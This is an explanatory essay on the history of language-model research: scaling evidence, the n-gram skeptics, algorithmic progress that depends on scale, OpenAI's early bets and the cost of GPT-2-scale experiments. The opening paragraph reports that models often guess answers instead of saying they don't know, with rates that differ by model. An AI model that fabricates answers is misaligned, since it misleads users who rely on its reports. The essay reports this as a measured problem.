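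Models also still make up answers. Artificial Analysis measured how often a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's November report, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index", gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

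This wide range suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not a fixed result of learning from text. Training after pretraining can even make a model's probabilities less reliable. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after later training.

### Objections that better performance can't answer

If meaning requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Koller defined it, a model could pass every test without understanding a word. Many researchers seem to accept that tests have limits here. In the 2022 survey, only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, fewer than thought a text-trained model could have it. Test scores also cannot settle Chomsky's complaint that prediction explains nothing. However, Bender and Koller's definition has failed as a basis for forecasting what models would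 be unable to do.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) was mostly about harm, and much of that argument doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. Bender, Gebru and colleagues objected that web text overrepresents some groups. OpenAI chose GPT-3's training pages partly for their similarity to pages linked from Reddit, and in 2016 two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The word list used to filter pornography out of C4, another web dataset, also removed pages by gay and transgender people. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers can document, which would rule out training sets of trillions of tokens.

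It also raised the question of who is accountable for what a model writes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A better translator would make that mistake less often. But readers have less reason to suspect an error as the output becomes more fluent, and no person takes responsibility for the words.

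## Why the same evidence looked weak at small scale and strong at large scale

For decades, capable researchers measured language models and drew opposite conclusions about them. The table lists the main signals.

| Date | Evidence and scale | Who read it | What they concluded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | A reader guesses letters, with up to 100 letters of context | Shannon | English carries about one bit per letter | Models predicted text better than people by 2022 |
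| 2001 | 284 million words; perplexity down 41% | Goodman | Better language models won't help speech recognizers in practice | N-gram models hit their limits, but neural models passed them |
| 2007 | 2 trillion tokens; translation improves with each doubling | Brants and colleagues | More text keeps helping | Neural translation overtook systems that used n-grams |
| 2010 | 6.4 million words; 18% fewer recognition errors | Mikolov and colleagues | Language modeling is more than counting | By 2016 an LSTM had less than half the perplexity of a five-gram model |
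| 2017 | 82 million reviews; one unit tracks sentiment | OpenAI | Prediction alone can teach useful concepts | GPT-1 and BERT set records in 2018 |
| January 2020 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Marcus | Learning from text had failed to produce understanding | GPT-3 fixed some of the failures and kept others |
| January 2020 | Many models, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Kaplan and colleagues | Loss will keep falling predictably | GPT-3's loss was almost exactly as predicted |
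| April 2020 | 17 billion parameters; LAMBADA up 1.5 points | Bisk and colleagues | More hardware and data are not the way forward | GPT-3 gained 8 more points, or 18 with examples in the prompt |

### What one bit per sentence can mean

Goodman discussed language models that score a whole sentence at once, so they can use facts about it, such as whether a given grammar allows it. He supposed that this fact was worth one bit per sentence, or 0.05 bits per word for an average sentence of 20 words, and considered that a small gain for a very complex feature. A gain of that size would lower the perplexity of a typical newspaper trigram model from 109 to about 105.

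The same bit can also reflect a large gain in competence. Suppose that real sentences are always grammatical, but a model gives half of its probability to ungrammatical ones. Ruling those out and doubling the probability of the rest saves exactly one bit per sentence, or 0.05 bits per word if sentences average 20 words. This raises the chance that the model writes a fully grammatical ten-sentence paragraph from 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, to 1.

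But a small reduction in average loss is not by itself evidence of a new ability. Slightly better estimates for thousands of common words could also reduce it by 0.05 bits, and a cache reduces it by more than that just by raising the probability of recent words. In 2001 nobody could tell from the average which kind of improvement had produced the reduction.

The average loss is easier to interpret today, but still has limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. But it also cites evidence that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

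### Level and slope

A single model gives a level of performance, while several sizes of the same model give a slope. Suppose that a useful system has to answer 30% of a set of factual questions. One researcher tests a model with 100 million parameters, which answers 1%. The score would have to rise thirtyfold, so the researcher reasonably looks for another method. A second researcher trains three sizes and gets 1%, 2% and 4%, with four times as many parameters at each step. The best score is still poor, but the second researcher can extrapolate:

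| Parameters | If each step adds 2 points | If each step doubles the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion (measured) | 4% | 4% |
| 6.4 billion | 6% | 8% |
| 26 billion | 8% | 16% |
| 102 billion | 10% | 32% |

The trend across small models is a reason to build a larger one, but it doesn't show whether the larger one will be useful. OpenAI faced this uncertainty before it built GPT-3. On one set of factual questions, GPT-2 scored 4.1% and its smallest version about 0.8%. A model of GPT-3's size would score about 10% if the score kept rising by the same number of points with each doubling in size, and about 90% if it kept rising by the same factor. GPT-3 scored 29.9%.

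The benefit of size can also be harder to detect among small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, after trying many combinations of training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they could see one clearly, and with 256 it was accurate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations at random therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the larger one. A researcher with small networks and little time for tuning could easily have concluded that size made no difference.

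### Gains that a recognizer could not register

Speech engineers judged a language model by how much it improved a speech recognizer. In Goodman's test, even a perfect language model could have removed only 49% of the errors, because often none of the candidate transcripts contained the correct words.

Most factual knowledge would have made far less difference to a speech recognizer's error rate. Suppose one word in 500 is a name that only someone who knows the facts could predict, and the recognizer already gets 95% of these names right from the sound. A language model that learned all of these facts would correct one word in 10,000, so an error rate of 10.1% would fall to 10.09%. The same model's score on direct questions about the facts could rise from 0% to 100%, but speech recognition doesn't involve answering questions.

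To save space and time, engineers of commercial recognizers also usually deleted the counts of rare word sequences, which better models needed. Goodman noted that without these counts, the choice of smoothing method stopped mattering, although Kneser-Ney smoothing had been the most important factor in reducing errors in his own experiments.

This was a sensible way to evaluate a component, and it guarded against changes that improved only perplexity. But it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of everything a language model might know. Google's translation system had a similar limit because it used Stupid Backoff scores only to rank translations.

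### A verdict on n-grams

The skeptics' measurements of n-gram models were accurate. In Goodman's tests, lengthening the n-grams from six words to seven saved only 0.01 bits, and if each further word had helped half as much as the one before, all further words together would have saved another 0.01. The best LSTM of 2016 needed 1.17 fewer bits per word than a five-gram model. The corpora differ, and much of the improvement probably came from treating similar words alike, but extrapolating from longer n-grams could not have predicted an improvement of that size.

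Many apparently new ideas turned out to repeat old ones. Goodman and Ciprian Chelba tested a structured language model, which Chelba had helped invent and which uses a parser to connect distant words. Adding it to a model with a cache cut perplexity by 8.8%. Adding it to a model with word clusters, which started at about the same perplexity, cut it by only 5.3%, or 60% as much. Goodman inferred that roughly 40% of the structured model's benefit was information that clusters already supplied. Chelba viewed the result more favorably than Goodman did.

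Goodman thought the early results of neural models were very good and did not extend his pessimism to them. Others generalized further than their evidence allowed. Some used Chomsky's proof about models with a fixed window to argue against statistical models of language in general, and some linguists expected recurrent networks to do little better than bigrams. That last guess was still defensible around 2003, because a neural network had only roughly tied with the best n-gram mixture on a small corpus, but it was no longer defensible by 2016.

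### Methods that change places

Researchers try new methods on small models because large ones are expensive, but the better method at small scale may be the worse one at large scale. Let $C$ be the training compute. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ with an old method and $C^{-\beta}$ with a new one. To reach the same loss, the old method needs $f(C)$ times as much compute as the new one, where

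$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.07 and $\beta$ is 0.10, the exponent is 0.3, and $f$ doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new method needs four times as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁵ operations. It will be equally efficient at 10¹⁷ and 32 times as efficient at 10²², but a laboratory that can afford to test it only at 10¹⁵ will reject it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers, using models of up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early transformer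 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

Better methods brought an estimated 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from training on more text relative to model size, as DeepMind recommended with Chinchilla. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that a decade of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity, would bring. Researchers with small budgets would therefore have been right to see little progress in methods.

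The large factors are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the analysis, about twice the revised figure. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, which is a serious possibility because small models are so sensitive to their settings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may favor large scale because researchers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked well at that scale.

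Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that methods designed for large models hurt small ones but made little difference as the models grew. Rankings can reverse over a fairly small increase in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned more from 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based corpus than from 24, but at 80 million parameters 24 passes were better by 0.139 nats.

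Tests on small models can also make a method look too good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest new training algorithms were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

A newer estimate gives methods a smaller role in the progress of leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes that progress mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. It finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Gundlach and colleagues that the largest developers gain most from new methods.

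Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single improvement that grows with compute can look like a steady stream of new ones when researchers keep comparing with an old model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as compute grows, one recent type of transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM increases by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

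### Bets on scale that lost

These explanations could make the early believers look wiser than they were, so a better test is what they wrote before they knew the outcome. OpenAI (2024) published some of its early emails during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. It chose and redacted them to support its case, but they were written before the outcome was known.

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now". He thought AI lacked key ideas, and that these mattered more than large clusters of computers. In a June 2017 update, he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, but he described self-play, in which agents improve by competing with each other, as the route to general AI. Although OpenAI had published its sentiment result two months earlier, he mentioned language only as something agents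 might invent among themselves.

A month later, Sutskever forecast that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem and there would be convincing chatbots. The chatbots arrived about two years late, and robotics was still far from solved in 2020. In January 2018 Greg Brockman still called self-play the "credible path", and he left the transformer and the sentiment result out of his list of the field's leading breakthroughs. That December, two months before GPT-2, Sam Altman reported "fast progress on language", after news of *Dota 2* and robot hands.

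OpenAI's leaders therefore recognized the importance of scale before they knew what to scale. They couldn't have learned that from a rising curve, since self-play also improved with more compute, and Google's n-gram models had improved with every doubling of text. The better reason to choose language was that web text contains examples of many tasks. OpenAI made that argument in its GPT-2 paper, before it knew how well GPT-3 would work.

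Later accounts make the development of GPT look more direct than it was. The Algorithmic Bridge retells a magazine feature in which Sutskever recognizes the transformer's importance immediately. He may have, but in the published part of his July 2017 email, written a month after the transformer paper appeared, he doesn't mention the transformer and expects the right algorithm to come from competition between simulated agents. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* relabels the sentiment network "GPT-0", which makes a narrow experiment look like the first step of a series.

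In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman connects OpenAI's 2026 model to a 2015 vision of an agent that works from screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse, although the company got there through text. But he also admits that he didn't expect people to love GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test the product before its release. This admission is more credible than a story of foresight, and it suggests that even the people closest to the evidence could misread it as late as 2022.

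### When the experiment became affordable

The decisive experiment was something like the GPT-2 study, in which several sizes of one model were trained on varied web text and tested without further training. Replicating the largest GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and *Addendum* describes one person's attempt to do it alone. If computing prices halved every two years, as Moore's law suggests, the same training would have cost 2.8 times as much in 2016, 11 times as much in 2012 and 128 times as much in 2005.

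The smallest GPT-2 needs about 8% as much compute as the largest for the same text. In the table, an LSTM as good as the largest GPT-2 needs 77 times as much compute as that model, based on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2017.

| Year | Largest GPT-2 | Smallest GPT-2 | LSTM as good as the largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $50,000 | $3,900 | $3.9 million |
| 2016 | $140,000 | $11,000 | $11 million |
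| 2012 | $570,000 | $44,000 | $44 million |
| 2005 | $6.4 million | $500,000 | $490 million |

These are rough figures for one successful run. The costs for 2005 are probably far too low, because researchers had no practical way to train networks on graphics processors yet. The last column could be too high, since Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at only 20 to 50 times. It could also be too low, because LSTMs made poor use of distant text and might not have followed a long prompt however much was spent on training.

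Even the smallest GPT-2 scored 46% on LAMBADA, a test on which the standard models of 2016 scored almost zero. By this estimate, a university laboratory could have paid for that result in 2012 if it had known how to build a transformer and had collected suitable web pages. With the networks available at the time, a convincing experiment would have cost millions of dollars even in 2016, and there was little reason to expect it to work.

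Time was another obstacle. At $1.50 an hour per graphics processor, $140,000 buys about 93,000 hours, so finishing in ten days would take nearly 400 processors training one model. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that combining many processors to speed up a single experiment had only recently become possible. He also thought breakthroughs came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments.

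By then the transformer existed and OpenAI had 600 graphics processors. Training the largest GPT-2 on them would have taken about 67,000 processor-hours, or two weeks on a third of them. Even if the chips were only half as fast as this estimate assumes, OpenAI could have run the experiment in the summer of 2017, about a year and a half before it announced GPT-2. It was asking for 5,000 processors at the time, mainly to train agents for *Dota 2* and robotics.
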